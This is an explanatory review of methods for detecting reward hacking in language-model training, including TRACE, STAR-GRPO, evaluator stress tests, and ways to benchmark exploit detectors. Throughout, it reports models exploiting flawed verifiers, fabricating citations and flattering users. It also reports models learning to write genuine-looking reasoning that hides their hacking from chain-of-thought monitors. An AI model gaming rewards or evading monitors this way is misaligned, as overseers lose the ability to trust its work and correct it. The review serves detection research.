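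More reasoning also has mixed effects. GPT-5 Mini took 0, 32 and 83 shortcuts at low, medium and high effort, which Helff and colleagues interpret as a sign that models can use extra computation to find exploits. But on the leaderboard, GPT-OSS 120B took 4, 57 and 11 at the same settings.

#### Training with and without the renamed check

Helff and colleagues tested whether the verifier causes the shortcuts by training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps. One copy earned its reward from the original check and the other from the renamed check. The maximum reward was 10.

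In the first run, the original and renamed scores rose together until about step 250. The original score then kept rising while the renamed score levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points by the end. Anyone who saw only the original score would have seen steady improvement. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero.

The second run shows that the renamed check removed the incentive to list names. Some rewarded rules may still have been bad, since a rule that overfits the colours and shapes scores the same on both checks. Like any test, the renamed check can no longer reveal exploits among the accepted answers once it becomes part of the reward.

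### Cutting the reasoning short

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a second model can monitor that text for signs of cheating. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), 72% of the exploits by models with visible reasoning came with an explicit rationale. A monitor that relies on a stated rationale would miss the other 28%.

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) proposes TRACE, a method that measures how much of its reasoning a model needs before it can earn the reward. The assumption is that exploiting a flaw takes less work than solving the task. A model that copies a leaked answer can give it almost immediately, even if it writes a long explanation afterwards.

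TRACE cuts off a model's written reasoning at a series of points and forces the model to answer at each one. For mathematics, it samples five answers at each point and records the share that earn the reward. For code, it samples one program at each point and usually records the share of tests the program passes. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of reasoning kept. It is unrelated to the AUROC, which measures a detector's performance.

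Here are two invented responses that both earn the full reward in the end:

| Response | 0% kept | 25% kept | 50% kept | 75% kept | 100% kept | TRACE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.275 |
| Copies a leaked answer | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.975 |

TRACE flags a response if its score is above the average for the model before training. This threshold requires no labelled exploits, but it assumes that the untrained model wasn't already exploiting the reward.

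#### The planted flaws

Wang and colleagues trained models on tasks with deliberate flaws. In one set of mathematics problems, the correct answer appeared before the question, disguised as a problem number. In another, the verifier accepted any negative number. For code, either the prompt contained a solution that the model was told not to use, or the verifier accepted any program containing the word "else".

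They labelled a response as exploiting the flaw if the model failed when given a wrong hint, or if the answer failed a verifier without the flaw. This method also scores responses under changed conditions, but unlike TRACE, it requires knowing what the flaw is.

The comparison used F1, the harmonic mean of a detector's precision and its detection rate. Wang and colleagues report that TRACE improved F1 on mathematics by over 65% compared with a 72-billion-parameter monitor that read the reasoning, and on code by over 30% compared with a 32-billion-parameter monitor. In a separate test on responses from a single model, TRACE reached an F1 of nearly 1.0 on mathematics, while the monitor levelled off near 0.7. On code, TRACE reached about 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1.

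An F1 score is hard to interpret without knowing how common exploits are in the test set. If half the responses are exploits, a detector that flags everything has an F1 of 0.67. TRACE's F1 of 0.6 on code is much better than the monitor's, but it doesn't establish that TRACE separates exploits from other responses well.

Some models exploited the flaw that accepted negative numbers by reasoning normally and then putting a minus sign in front of the final answer. This was hard for the monitor to detect because the text looked almost the same as an honest solution. When TRACE forced the models to answer early, they gave negative numbers at every point.

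TRACE scores may also help locate an unknown flaw. Wang and colleagues divided responses into two groups by score and asked a language model to compare them. The model identified the leaked problem numbers, but the prompt had already told it that exploited cases typically have hints at the beginning of the question. The result therefore shows that the groups were informative, but not that the model could have found the flaw without that guidance.

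#### Exploits that require as much reasoning as honest work

If an exploit takes as much reasoning as solving the task, the two reward curves can coincide, and TRACE then can't distinguish exploiting from solving. Wang and colleagues made some hints harder to use by replacing the answer with a calculation, such as 3×3+3 for 12. Models took longer to learn to exploit these hints, but eventually earned nearly the full reward.

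The 72-billion-parameter monitor caught these exploits more easily than ones based on a direct hint, because the models had to write out the calculation. The experiment did not test TRACE on these exploits. The result suggests running the monitor alongside TRACE, since an exploit that requires more written work gives a monitor more to read.

Honest work can also get a high TRACE score when it requires little reasoning. For example, a model may know the answer to an easy question at once and still write a long explanation. Multiple-choice questions can cause the same problem because a model can often guess the answer. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring how much the scores rise on questions known to have no flaw, and adjusting the threshold to match.

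Genuine learning could also raise the score if it let a model solve the same problems with less reasoning. In these experiments, however, the scores of models trained without an exploitable flaw stayed flat under one training algorithm and fell under another.

A developer might also penalise high TRACE scores during training. Wang and colleagues expect a model would then learn to reveal the exploited answer only at the end of its reasoning, although they didn't test this. One small model had already learned to skip the reasoning altogether, so TRACE had no reasoning to truncate.

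### Trusting a reward less when two scores disagree

STAR-GRPO scores two representations of the same answer during training and uses the difference to decide how much the reward should count. The first experiment by Tian and colleagues addresses the token-numbering flaw described earlier. The observed score comes from the raw token numbers and the canonical score from the readable text. The discrepancy is

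$$D = R_{\text{observed}} - R_{\text{canonical}}.$$

Some discrepancy is normal, so the method first measures it on trusted answers. It converts each new discrepancy into a standardised value $S$, by subtracting the typical discrepancy and dividing by the typical spread. It also sets a threshold $q$ that about 95% of trusted answers fall below. The weight of an answer is then

$$w = e^{-\lambda \max(0,\,S-q)},$$

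where $\lambda$ controls how quickly trust falls. An answer below the threshold keeps its full weight of 1. With $\lambda = 1$, an answer two units above the threshold has a weight of about 0.14.

If new honest answers resemble the trusted ones, the method reduces the weight of at most 5% of them, apart from chance variation in the trusted sample. But training changes the model, so its later answers may not resemble the trusted ones. Tian and colleagues show that the 5% limit then rises by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions.

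GRPO has to apply the weights before it normalises the scores, because it compares each answer with others to the same prompt. Suppose seven of eight answers score 0 and an exploited one scores 10. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the exploited answer a training signal of about +2.65 and each of the others −0.38. Reducing the exploited answer's weight to 0.01 after this step shrinks its own signal to about 0.03, but the other seven are still penalised at −0.38.

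STAR-GRPO instead uses the weights when it calculates the group's baseline. Tian and colleagues prove that the exploited answer's signal is then at most 0.01 in size, and that each other answer's signal is at most 0.01/7, about 0.0014. The method also scales the whole group's signals by its average weight, so a group of mostly suspicious answers has little effect on training.

#### The token-numbering experiment

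In the first experiment, a model with one billion parameters trained on 10,000 prompts from real conversations. STAR-GRPO used the canonical score as the reward and used the discrepancy only to set the weights. The canonical score on test prompts rose from 3.1 to 4.9 over 855 steps, and the exploitable score ended at −0.6. Ordinary training on the exploitable score had raised that score to 9.6 and produced answers that ran to the length limit.

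Most of the benefit may have come from using a better reward. In a control run, Tian and colleagues trained a model on the canonical score with ordinary GRPO. Its canonical score rose by 3.2 points, compared with 1.8 for STAR-GRPO. Late in training, its answers averaged 372 tokens, while STAR-GRPO's averaged 1,881.

Each method had only one run, and the two runs also averaged their training signals differently, so this doesn't prove that the weighting did harm. But the average weight never fell below 0.98, so the method rarely had much to correct. An engineer with a sound second score should probably try training on it directly before adding the weighting.

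#### The medical experiment

The second experiment is a better test of the weighting because the flawed reward remained the training target. A model with 4 billion parameters answered medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini graded each answer against a list of criteria. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite graded the same answer without the list, and STAR-GRPO gave less weight to answers whose GPT-4o-mini grade exceeded the Gemini grade by more than about 0.16. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the results but played no part in training.

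| Measure | Ordinary GRPO | STAR-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Training grader's score | 0.564 | 0.549 |
| Independent judge's score | 0.271 | 0.317 |
| Gap between the two | 0.294 | 0.232 |
| Credited criteria that the independent judge rejected | 24.6% | 22.0% |

STAR-GRPO had the lower training score and the higher independent score, so choosing by reward alone would have picked the wrong model. Most of the gap between the graders' scores remained. The experiment had one run per method, and no run trained on the second grader's score or on an average of the two, so it doesn't show whether weighting is the best way to use a second grader.

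### Exploits that shift both scores

An answer that fools both graders equally does not increase their disagreement. Suppose an honest answer receives grades of 0.50 and 0.45. Adding an invented citation raises both by 0.20, to 0.70 and 0.65. The grades differ by 0.05 in both cases, so STAR-GRPO gives both answers full weight.

Part (ii) of Theorem 3.1 by Tian and colleagues states this in general. If an exploit adds the same amount $B$ to every score, then

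$$(R_1 + B) - (R_2 + B) = R_1 - R_2,$$

even if $B$ varies at random from answer to answer. The differences have the same distribution with and without the exploit, so the TV distance between them is zero. The false-alarm and miss rates of any detector that uses only the differences therefore add up to at least 1.

A detector that keeps both scores could still flag answers when both are unusually high, but that helps only if genuine answers seldom score so highly. If genuine improvement raises both scores in the same way as exploitation, the pairs of scores have the same distribution in both cases, and no detector that uses only these scores can do better than chance.

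*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) uses a test that rewrites an answer in a different format, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headers, and has the judge score it again. The test also rewrites the content while keeping the format. It flags the answer if the change in format accounts for most of the fall in score.

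The test caught 76.4% of the exploits that depended on format. Akter and colleagues then tried three kinds of exploit that survive reformatting, with 150 examples of each. The test caught 18.3% of fabricated citations, 14.2% of confident falsehoods and 11.7% of answers that flattered the user by agreeing. They report a false-alarm rate of 6.2% for their standard settings. If that rate applies here, balanced accuracy was about 0.85 for format exploits but only 0.53 to 0.56 for the others.

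The paper's headline results are less useful for judging the method. The reported precision of 74.2% and detection rate of 78.6% come from a combination of detectors, one of which tracks agreement between the judge and human raters. The paper also gives two different F1 scores for the combination, 0.763 and 0.734.

The formula for deciding whether format dominates is also flawed. It divides the fall in score from reformatting by the sum of the falls from reformatting and from rewriting the content, and the paper states that the result lies between 0 and 1. But in one of the paper's examples, reformatting lowered the score by 0.31 and rewriting the content raised it by 0.12, so the formula gives 0.31/(0.31 − 0.12), or about 1.6.

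### Correct answers that fail the altered check

A change meant to be harmless may alter the meaning of an answer. Akter and colleagues automatically checked whether each rewritten version meant the same as the original. Of the reformatted versions, 5.8% failed these checks, and when they did, the false-alarm rate rose from 6.2% to 18.3%.

The verifier can also reject a correct answer because of how it is written. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote correct mathematical answers in equivalent forms and gave them to four widely used verifiers. They accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers, counting only the kinds of rewriting each was supposed to handle. For one verifier, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures; adding a full stop could be enough to get a correct answer rejected.

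With the best of these verifiers, about 95% of genuine answers would still pass after rewriting, as in the renaming example, but with the worst only 54% would. If 20% of exploited answers still passed, the TV distance would fall from 0.75 to about 0.34 with the worst verifier, and the detector would wrongly flag 46% of genuine answers.

One of the verifiers accepted 87.3% of the rewritten answers and crashed on the rest without returning a verdict because it couldn't read them. Xin recommends reporting such cases separately from rejections. A detector that counted them as rejections would treat a fault in the verifier as evidence of exploitation.

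Asking the model to solve the altered task from scratch also causes false alarms. A model that honestly solves a type of task 80% of the time will fail 20% of the altered versions by chance. If the engineer lets the model try five times and flags it only when all five attempts fail, the false-alarm rate falls to about 0.03%, provided the attempts are independent. Rescoring the original answer, as in the train tasks, avoids this problem.

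Before looking for exploits, an engineer can measure the false-alarm rate by applying the change to answers known to be correct. If 10 out of 200 such answers fail, the rate is probably between 3% and 9%. These answers should resemble the ones the detector will later classify, since a check that accepts short reference solutions may reject the longer ones a model writes.

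## Testing whether a detector does better than the reward

Suppose a company offers a detector of exploitation with an AUROC of 0.95. Part of that figure may come from information that the reward already provides, and part from the way the company assembled its test cases. A buyer can check for both as follows:

1. List everything the detector receives, and find out where the exploited and genuine test cases came from.
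2. Score a reward-only detector on the same cases.
3. Repeat the comparison among cases with equal rewards.
4. Calculate the results separately for each source of data.
5. Put a confidence interval on each result and on the difference between the two detectors.

The small transcript-reading model built by Belenky and colleagues makes a good worked example, because they published the counts needed for a reward-only baseline.

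### What the detector receives

Their data come from *Terminal Wrench* (2026), a collection of records of AI agents attempting command-line tasks that have exploitable tests. To obtain exploits, its creators instructed the agents in their prompts to look for ways around the tests. A detector that receives the full record can therefore score well by recognising the instruction instead of the exploit. Belenky and colleagues found that a classifier using only the words in an agent's first two actions reached an AUROC of about 0.97 this way.

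The collection also contains a second version of each exploited record, in which a language model removed the instruction and rewrote the agent's messages to leave out explicit mentions of hacking. Belenky and colleagues judged that 1,246 of the 3,632 rewritten records (34%) still referred to the agent's assignment, and dropped them.

A third version leaves out the agent's commentary and keeps only its commands and their results. *Terminal Wrench* reports that GPT-5.4, as judge, had an AUROC of 0.97 on the original version, 0.95 on the rewritten one and 0.92 on the one without commentary. At a 5% false-alarm rate, its detection rate fell from 82% to 62% and then to 44%. However, the genuine records have the same average score, 0.1777, in all three comparisons, which suggests that only the exploited records had their commentary removed. An agent that writes no commentary would write none during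 honest work either, so the last comparison doesn't measure how well the judge works from actions alone.

### The reward-only baseline

After cleaning, Belenky and colleagues had 7,114 records:

| Type of record | Told to hack | Rewarded | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited | yes | yes | 2,386 |
| Genuine | yes | yes | 1,164 |
| Genuine | no | yes | 2,352 |
| Failed attempt | yes | no | 1,212 |

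The 2,386 exploits form one group. The other group has 4,728 records, of which 3,516 are rewarded genuine cases and 1,212 are failures. A detector that flags every rewarded record catches all the exploits and has a false-alarm rate of 3,516/4,728, or 74%. An exploit outranks every failure and ties with every rewarded genuine case, so

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1{,}212}{4{,}728} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{3{,}516}{4{,}728} \approx 0.63.$$

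This baseline beats chance only because it rules out the failed attempts. That doesn't require a detector, since an attempt that earned no reward can't have gained reward by exploitation. The rewarded records all have the same reward, so the baseline's AUROC among them is exactly 0.5.

The failures are also doubtful as negative examples, because an agent instructed to hack may have tried and failed. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that combines eleven datasets including this one, excludes these attempts as ambiguous.

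The next table compares the baseline with the detectors. The reward-only rows use all the cleaned records, and the other rows use a test set of 690 records from tasks that were not in the small model's training data.

| Detector | Cases compared with the exploits | AUROC | Detection rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | all others | 0.63 | 7% |
| Reward only | rewarded genuine | 0.50 | 5% |
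| Small model, full text | all others | 0.947 | 83% |
| Small model, full text | genuine, never told to hack | 0.965 | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 as judge | genuine, never told to hack | 0.951 | 71% |
| Small model, trained without the agent's commentary | all others | 0.763 | 23% |
| Small model, commentary removed only at test time | all others | 0.621 | 9% |

With the full text, the small model does much better than the reward. When the researchers trained it on commentary and then removed the commentary for the test, its AUROC was 0.621, about the same as that of the reward alone. It could have reached that figure just by recognising failed attempts, so comparing it with chance would not tell a buyer whether this version had found any evidence of exploitation in the agents' actions.

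### Comparing cases with equal rewards

Medical statisticians face a similar problem when a variable such as a patient's age affects both a test result and the chance of disease. *Bayesian nonparametric inference for the covariate-adjusted ROC curve* (2018) explains that the ordinary ROC curve then includes accuracy that comes from that variable rather than the test, and can make the test look better or worse than it is. The usual remedy, implemented in the statistical software *ROCnReg* (2020), is to calculate a curve for each value of the variable and average the curves, weighted by how common each value is among diseased patients.

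For a detector of exploitation, the variable is the reward. Let $A_r$ be the detector's AUROC among cases with reward $r$, and let $P_1(r)$ again be the share of exploited cases that have that reward. The reward-matched AUROC is

$$A_{\text{matched}} = \sum_r P_1(r)\,A_r.$$

A reward-only detector always scores 0.5 on this measure, so a detector that reliably scores above 0.5 is using information that the reward doesn't contain. If the reward is continuous, the tester can group cases into narrow bands of reward. Rewards can still differ within a band, especially a wide one, so the tester should check that the result holds with narrower bands.

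Every exploit in the worked example earned a reward, so the matched AUROC is the AUROC among rewarded records. Belenky and colleagues compared the two detectors on 442 rewarded records, 223 exploited and 219 genuine. The small model scored 0.965 and the judge 0.951. This comparison is fairer than one using the small model's lower figures, 0.947 and 83%, which came from a test with additional genuine cases that the judge didn't have to classify.

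#### A second difference between the groups

In the 442 reward-matched records, the creators had told every exploiting agent to hack and none of the genuine ones, so a detector that recognised only the effects of that instruction would have a perfect AUROC. The judge seems to have responded to the instruction. Its median suspicion score was 0.94 for agents that were told to hack but had no rewarded exploit, and 0.05 for agents that were not told to hack.

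Belenky and colleagues left the second group out when they tested the judge, reasoning that it was right to flag visible talk of hacking. That makes sense for a tool meant to find agents with bad instructions, but if the goal is to find exploited rewards, flags on agents in that group that solved the task honestly are false alarms.

The fair test would compare the exploits only with rewarded genuine records from agents that had the same instruction. Belenky and colleagues don't report that figure, but their other results put a limit on it. The AUROC against a mixed group of genuine cases is the weighted average of the AUROCs against its parts. The small model scored 0.947 against all 467 non-exploits in the test set and 0.965 against the 219 that had no instruction. Its AUROC against the 248 instructed ones is therefore

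$$\frac{467 \times 0.9467 - 219 \times 0.9650}{248} \approx 0.93.$$

In the full data, about half of the instructed non-exploits earned no reward. If the test set has the same mix, and the model ranked every exploit above every unrewarded non-exploit, its AUROC against the rewarded half would still be about 0.86. So the model used information beyond the reward and the instruction.

The detector may have learned to recognize the style of the language model that rewrote the messages, because *Terminal Wrench* provides rewritten messages only for exploited records. The version trained without commentary can't do that, so its AUROC of 0.763 is safer evidence that the agents' actions reveal exploitation. That figure also includes failed attempts, though, and by the same calculation, its AUROC among rewarded records could be as low as about 0.68.

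### Close averages and different authors

The test in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* matches rewards more loosely. All the answers scored above 0.85, with averages of 0.91 for the genuine ones and 0.89 for the exploitative ones. The detector, called the auditor, is a small neural network that takes as input the reward model's internal state, the list of numbers from which the model's last step calculates the reward. The auditor's average confidence that an answer was genuine was 0.89 for the genuine answers and 0.21 for the exploitative ones. The internal state apparently contains information that the reward model discards when it reduces the state to one number.

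Two distributions can differ even when their averages are close. Suppose half of the genuine answers score 0.87 and half score 0.95, while every exploitative answer scores 0.89. The averages are again 0.91 and 0.89, but a detector that flags only scores of 0.89 makes no mistakes.

The reported averages imply that the distributions differ. If no reward can exceed 1, all the selected rewards lie in a range of 0.15, so the averages can differ by at most 0.15 times the TV distance. A difference of 0.02 therefore requires a TV distance of at least 0.13. With that distance, the best reward-only detector could reach a balanced accuracy of about 0.57 on these answers, probably by treating lower rewards as more suspicious. A tester should calculate the reward's AUROC on the same answers and check on held-out cases whether a more flexible rule does better.

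The two groups also had different authors. The genuine answers were preferred responses from an existing dataset, and the exploitative ones came from a model trained to find exploits, so the auditor may partly have learned to tell the authors apart. It was less accurate on unfamiliar exploits. On code, its AUROC was 0.84 when it was trained on code, but 0.55 to 0.58 when it was trained on flattery or padded answers.

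A simple calculation can show when a detector's published figures come from different data. An ROC curve never falls, so if it passes through a false-alarm rate of $x$ and a detection rate of $y$, the area under it is at least $(1-x)\,y$. For exploits in code, the auditor's two error rates were 5.6% and 5.2%, which implies an AUROC of at least 0.944 × 0.948, or about 0.89. The reported AUROC is 0.84, so it and the error rates can't have been measured on the same answers. A buyer would want to know which set of answers is closer to the ones they need to check.

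In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned one version of a language model on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions, then trained a classifier to tell the two versions' internal activity apart. The labels depended only on which version wrote the answer, so everything from the first version counted as hacking. When they applied the classifier to versions trained on mixtures of the two kinds of data, its scores generally rose with the share of hacking examples, as they would if it detected what a version had been trained on rather than whether an answer was an exploit.

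Measured against GPT-4o's judgements of the answers, the classifier's F1 was between 0.78 and 0.96 for the versions of the model trained entirely on hacking. But flagging every answer would also give a high F1 if most of the answers were hacks. A clearer test would be whether the classifier separates hacks from genuine answers by the same version of the model.

### Separate results for each source

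Combining datasets can raise or lower a detector's AUROC. Suppose source A contains 90 exploited and 10 genuine cases, and source B contains 10 exploited and 90 genuine. A detector gives every case from A a score of 1 and every case from B a score of 0. Within each source its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. On the pooled cases its AUROC is 0.81 + 0.18/2 = 0.90, because most exploited cases come from A and most genuine cases from B.

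Pooling sources can also make a good detector look worse than it is. Suppose each source has equal numbers of exploited and genuine cases. In source A, exploited cases score 0.9 and genuine ones 0.6. In source B, the scores are 0.5 and 0.2. The detector separates the cases perfectly within each source, but exploited cases from B score below genuine cases from A, so its pooled AUROC is only 0.75. Its user needs a different threshold for each source to separate the cases correctly.

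Quan and colleagues tested language models as detectors on 5,021 cases from six sources. Two of the sources, MALT and TRACE, contain long records of agents using tools. (This TRACE is a dataset, unrelated to the method of the same name that cuts reasoning short.) The table shows the five models they tested on all six sources.

| Model | Pooled AUROC | Average of the six sources | MALT and TRACE | Other four sources |
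|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 0.943 | 0.878 | 0.978 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 0.951 | 0.902 | 0.978 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 0.933 | 0.847 | 0.958 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 0.891 | 0.791 | 0.913 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 0.857 | 0.871 | 0.805 |

Quan and colleagues warn that pooling sources can raise a detector's score by comparing easy exploits from one source with easy genuine cases from another. In their data, the size of the sources probably matters more. Each source has roughly as many exploited cases as genuine ones, so a detector gains little by recognising the source. But the four sources other than MALT and TRACE supply 81% of the cases, and GPT-5 Nano does worst on those four. For someone who wants to monitor agents that use tools, the separate results show that GPT-5 Nano ranks such cases about as well as Qwen 3.5 Flash does, although its pooled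 AUROC is far lower.

The separate results don't show why MALT and TRACE are harder for most of the models, because the records in these two datasets differ from the others in length, type of task and labelling method, as well as in tool use.

If a company trained its detector, the buyer should also ask for results on sources left out of training. Quan and colleagues trained a small language model on cases from all six sources, and it reached an AUROC of 0.997 on new cases from those sources. When they left out one source at a time and tested on it, the average AUROC was 0.895. For one source, training lowered the AUROC from 0.869 to 0.729.

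Some of this difference may come from features of a dataset that are unrelated to exploitation in general. In one of the six sources, Quan and colleagues label a record as hacking exactly when a particular line of code is missing from the agent's rewritten test file. A text search for that line would match the labels perfectly but be useless on other datasets.

### How certain the comparison is

The small model's AUROC of 0.947 would have a 95% interval of about ±0.02 if the 690 test records were independent. But the records come from only about a tenth of the 331 tasks in *Terminal Wrench*, so the interval is probably wider.

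The tester can allow for this by resampling whole tasks, as Ghosh did. This is a form of bootstrapping, which *Nonparametric Covariate Adjustment for Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves* (2009) recommends for AUROCs adjusted for another variable. Both detectors classify the same cases and tend to do poorly on the same ones, so the tester should calculate both AUROCs on each resample and record the difference.

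On the 442 shared records, the small model's AUROC is 0.014 higher than the judge's. Each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.01, so this difference isn't enough to say which is better overall. Detection rates at 5% false alarms differ much more, 91% against 71%. But at that false-alarm rate, only about 11 of the 219 genuine records score above the threshold, so a few unusual records could move the threshold. The tester should also fix the threshold before looking at the test cases.

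A detector may also vary from one training run to the next. In *SIFT*, Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) studied detectors of unfaithful reasoning, which is written reasoning that doesn't reflect how a model reached its answer. They checked how often a detector's verdict changed after an edit that shouldn't have mattered, such as a paraphrase. More than 80% of the disagreement came from random seeds rather than the edits. Combining four runs of an ordinary detector was nearly as stable as using a method designed for stability, with scores of 0.71 and 0.72. A company that reports only one training run may therefore be leaving out a large source of error.

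### Information that a detector fails to use

A detector can do no better than its input allows, but it can do much worse. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, work this out for monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Let $X$ be the prompt, $Z$ the reasoning, $O$ the final output and $Y$ a property of the output, such as whether a program exploits its tests. Let $\delta$ be the gain in accuracy when the best possible monitor sees the reasoning as well as the prompt. They prove that

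$$0 \le \delta \le \sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z \mid X)},$$

with the mutual information in natural units, of which one is about 1.44 bits. If the reasoning provides no information about exploitation beyond the prompt, the gain is zero.

The same formula applies to a reward. In the earlier example with pass rates of 80% and 90%, the reward provided 0.014 bits, or about 0.01 natural units. The formula limits the gain in accuracy to 14 percentage points, and the actual gain was 5.

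Information about the output isn't enough for a gain, because it may concern the wrong feature of the output. It follows from a result by Anwar and colleagues that the information about exploitation is the information about the whole output, minus the part that concerns its other features:

$$I(Y;Z \mid X) = I(O;Z \mid X) - I(O;Z \mid Y,X).$$

If a model's notes on the leap-year task give only the variable names it will use, they help predict the program but not whether it is a lookup table. The difference between the two terms on the right is then zero.

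Even information about exploitation may not improve accuracy, as in the earlier case where a pass raised the probability of exploitation only from 10% to 11%.

A real monitor can also be less accurate than the best possible one. Anwar and colleagues show that the difference in accuracy is at most $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is no larger than the sum of two errors. The first, the information gap, measures how badly the monitor predicts the output from the reasoning. For example, a monitor might read "handle the known cases" and fail to predict that the model will write a lookup table. The second, elicitation error, measures how badly the monitor judges an output that it has predicted correctly. For example, it might predict the lookup table but not classify it as exploitation.

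*Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) found what looks like the second error. In its test environment, both hacking and honest failure could leave an agent's score higher than its real progress. Small monitors could not tell the two apart, and changing their instructions only traded misses for false alarms. A more capable monitor given the same inputs met the standard the study had set in advance. But when an agent used an exploit that the monitor's instructions hadn't described, this monitor usually described the action correctly without judging it to be manipulation. A smaller monitor reliably flagged the same exploit, but the reasons it gave were false. Fixed rules were the best detectors of known exploits, so a buyer should include them as a baseline along with the reward. The study used one environment and small agents.

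Removing part of a detector's input can show whether the detector was using it well. Quan and colleagues deleted the reasoning from their records and scored them again. Qwen 3.5 Flash's AUROC fell from 0.977 to 0.950, so the reasoning had contained useful information. A much smaller Qwen model's AUROC rose from 0.779 to 0.849. Deleting text can't add information, so the smaller model must have been using the full record badly.

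#### Showing a monitor the score

The study of rubric-based training by Wang and colleagues tested whether the reward helps a detector that already reads answers. In the six runs where the model had learned to exploit the planted bias, one monitor read the model's outputs step by step, and a second did the same but also saw the scores. Both failed to raise an alarm in the same three runs. In the other three, they had to locate the step at which exploitation began:

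| Actual onset | Monitor without scores | Monitor with scores |
|---|---|---|
| 478 | 332 | 290 |
| 116 | 169 | 190 |
| 301 | 283 | 263 |

The errors add up to 217 steps without the scores and 300 with them. This doesn't mean the scores contained no information, since the second monitor could have ignored them. Three runs are also too few to conclude that scores do harm.

An agent that could compare early and late outputs, run calculations and narrow its search found the onset of exploitation in all six runs, with a total error of 120 steps. It saw the scores too, so the improvement over the second monitor came mainly from how it used the log. All six runs contained exploitation, so the comparison doesn't measure false alarms.

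#### Training can change the evidence

A detector may become less accurate as the model it monitors continues to train. Anwar and colleagues trained models on tasks with known flaws while another model monitored their reasoning for signs of hacking. The monitor's accuracy fell sharply in a mathematics task where any negative answer earned the full reward, and in a task of translating theorems into a formal language. Nothing in the training rewarded the models for deceiving the monitor, but they wrote reasoning that looked genuine and then gave an output that exploited the flaw.

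When the researchers also rewarded models for passing the monitor, its accuracy fell further. In a coding task, the model hacked less for about 400 steps, then learned to hide its hacking from the monitor and began hacking more again. Adding a reward for reasoning that helped predict the output kept the monitor accurate on the coding and mathematics tasks, but worked less well on the theorems. A buyer who plans to use a detector during training should therefore test it on outputs from late in training, after the model has had time to adapt.

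### Exploits that look genuine in every input

The proof for reward-only detectors still holds if $r$ stands for everything the detector receives, such as the program, the reasoning or the model's internal activity, instead of just the reward. If exploited and genuine cases produce the same distribution of that input, the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate. Mohammad and colleagues prove a result of this kind for detectors that change a model's written reasoning and observe how its answer responds. No such detector can tell a faithful model from an unfaithful one if their answers respond identically to those changes.

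Often only some exploits look genuine. If 30% of exploits produce records with the same distribution as genuine ones, the TV distance is at most 0.70 and balanced accuracy is at most 0.85, however good the detector is on the rest. Most of the hacks that Belenky and colleagues' model missed when trained without commentary consisted of ordinary commands for listing, reading and searching files, which honest agents also use. In *Terminal Wrench*, rewriting the agents' messages reduced detection most for exploits that resemble legitimate work, such as replacing the required algorithm with a simpler one.

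A test set can hide this limit if its labels come from the same input that the detector reads. For example, labels based on the reward make a reward-only detector look more accurate than it is. Labels from an audit of the results or a run on hidden tests avoid this problem.
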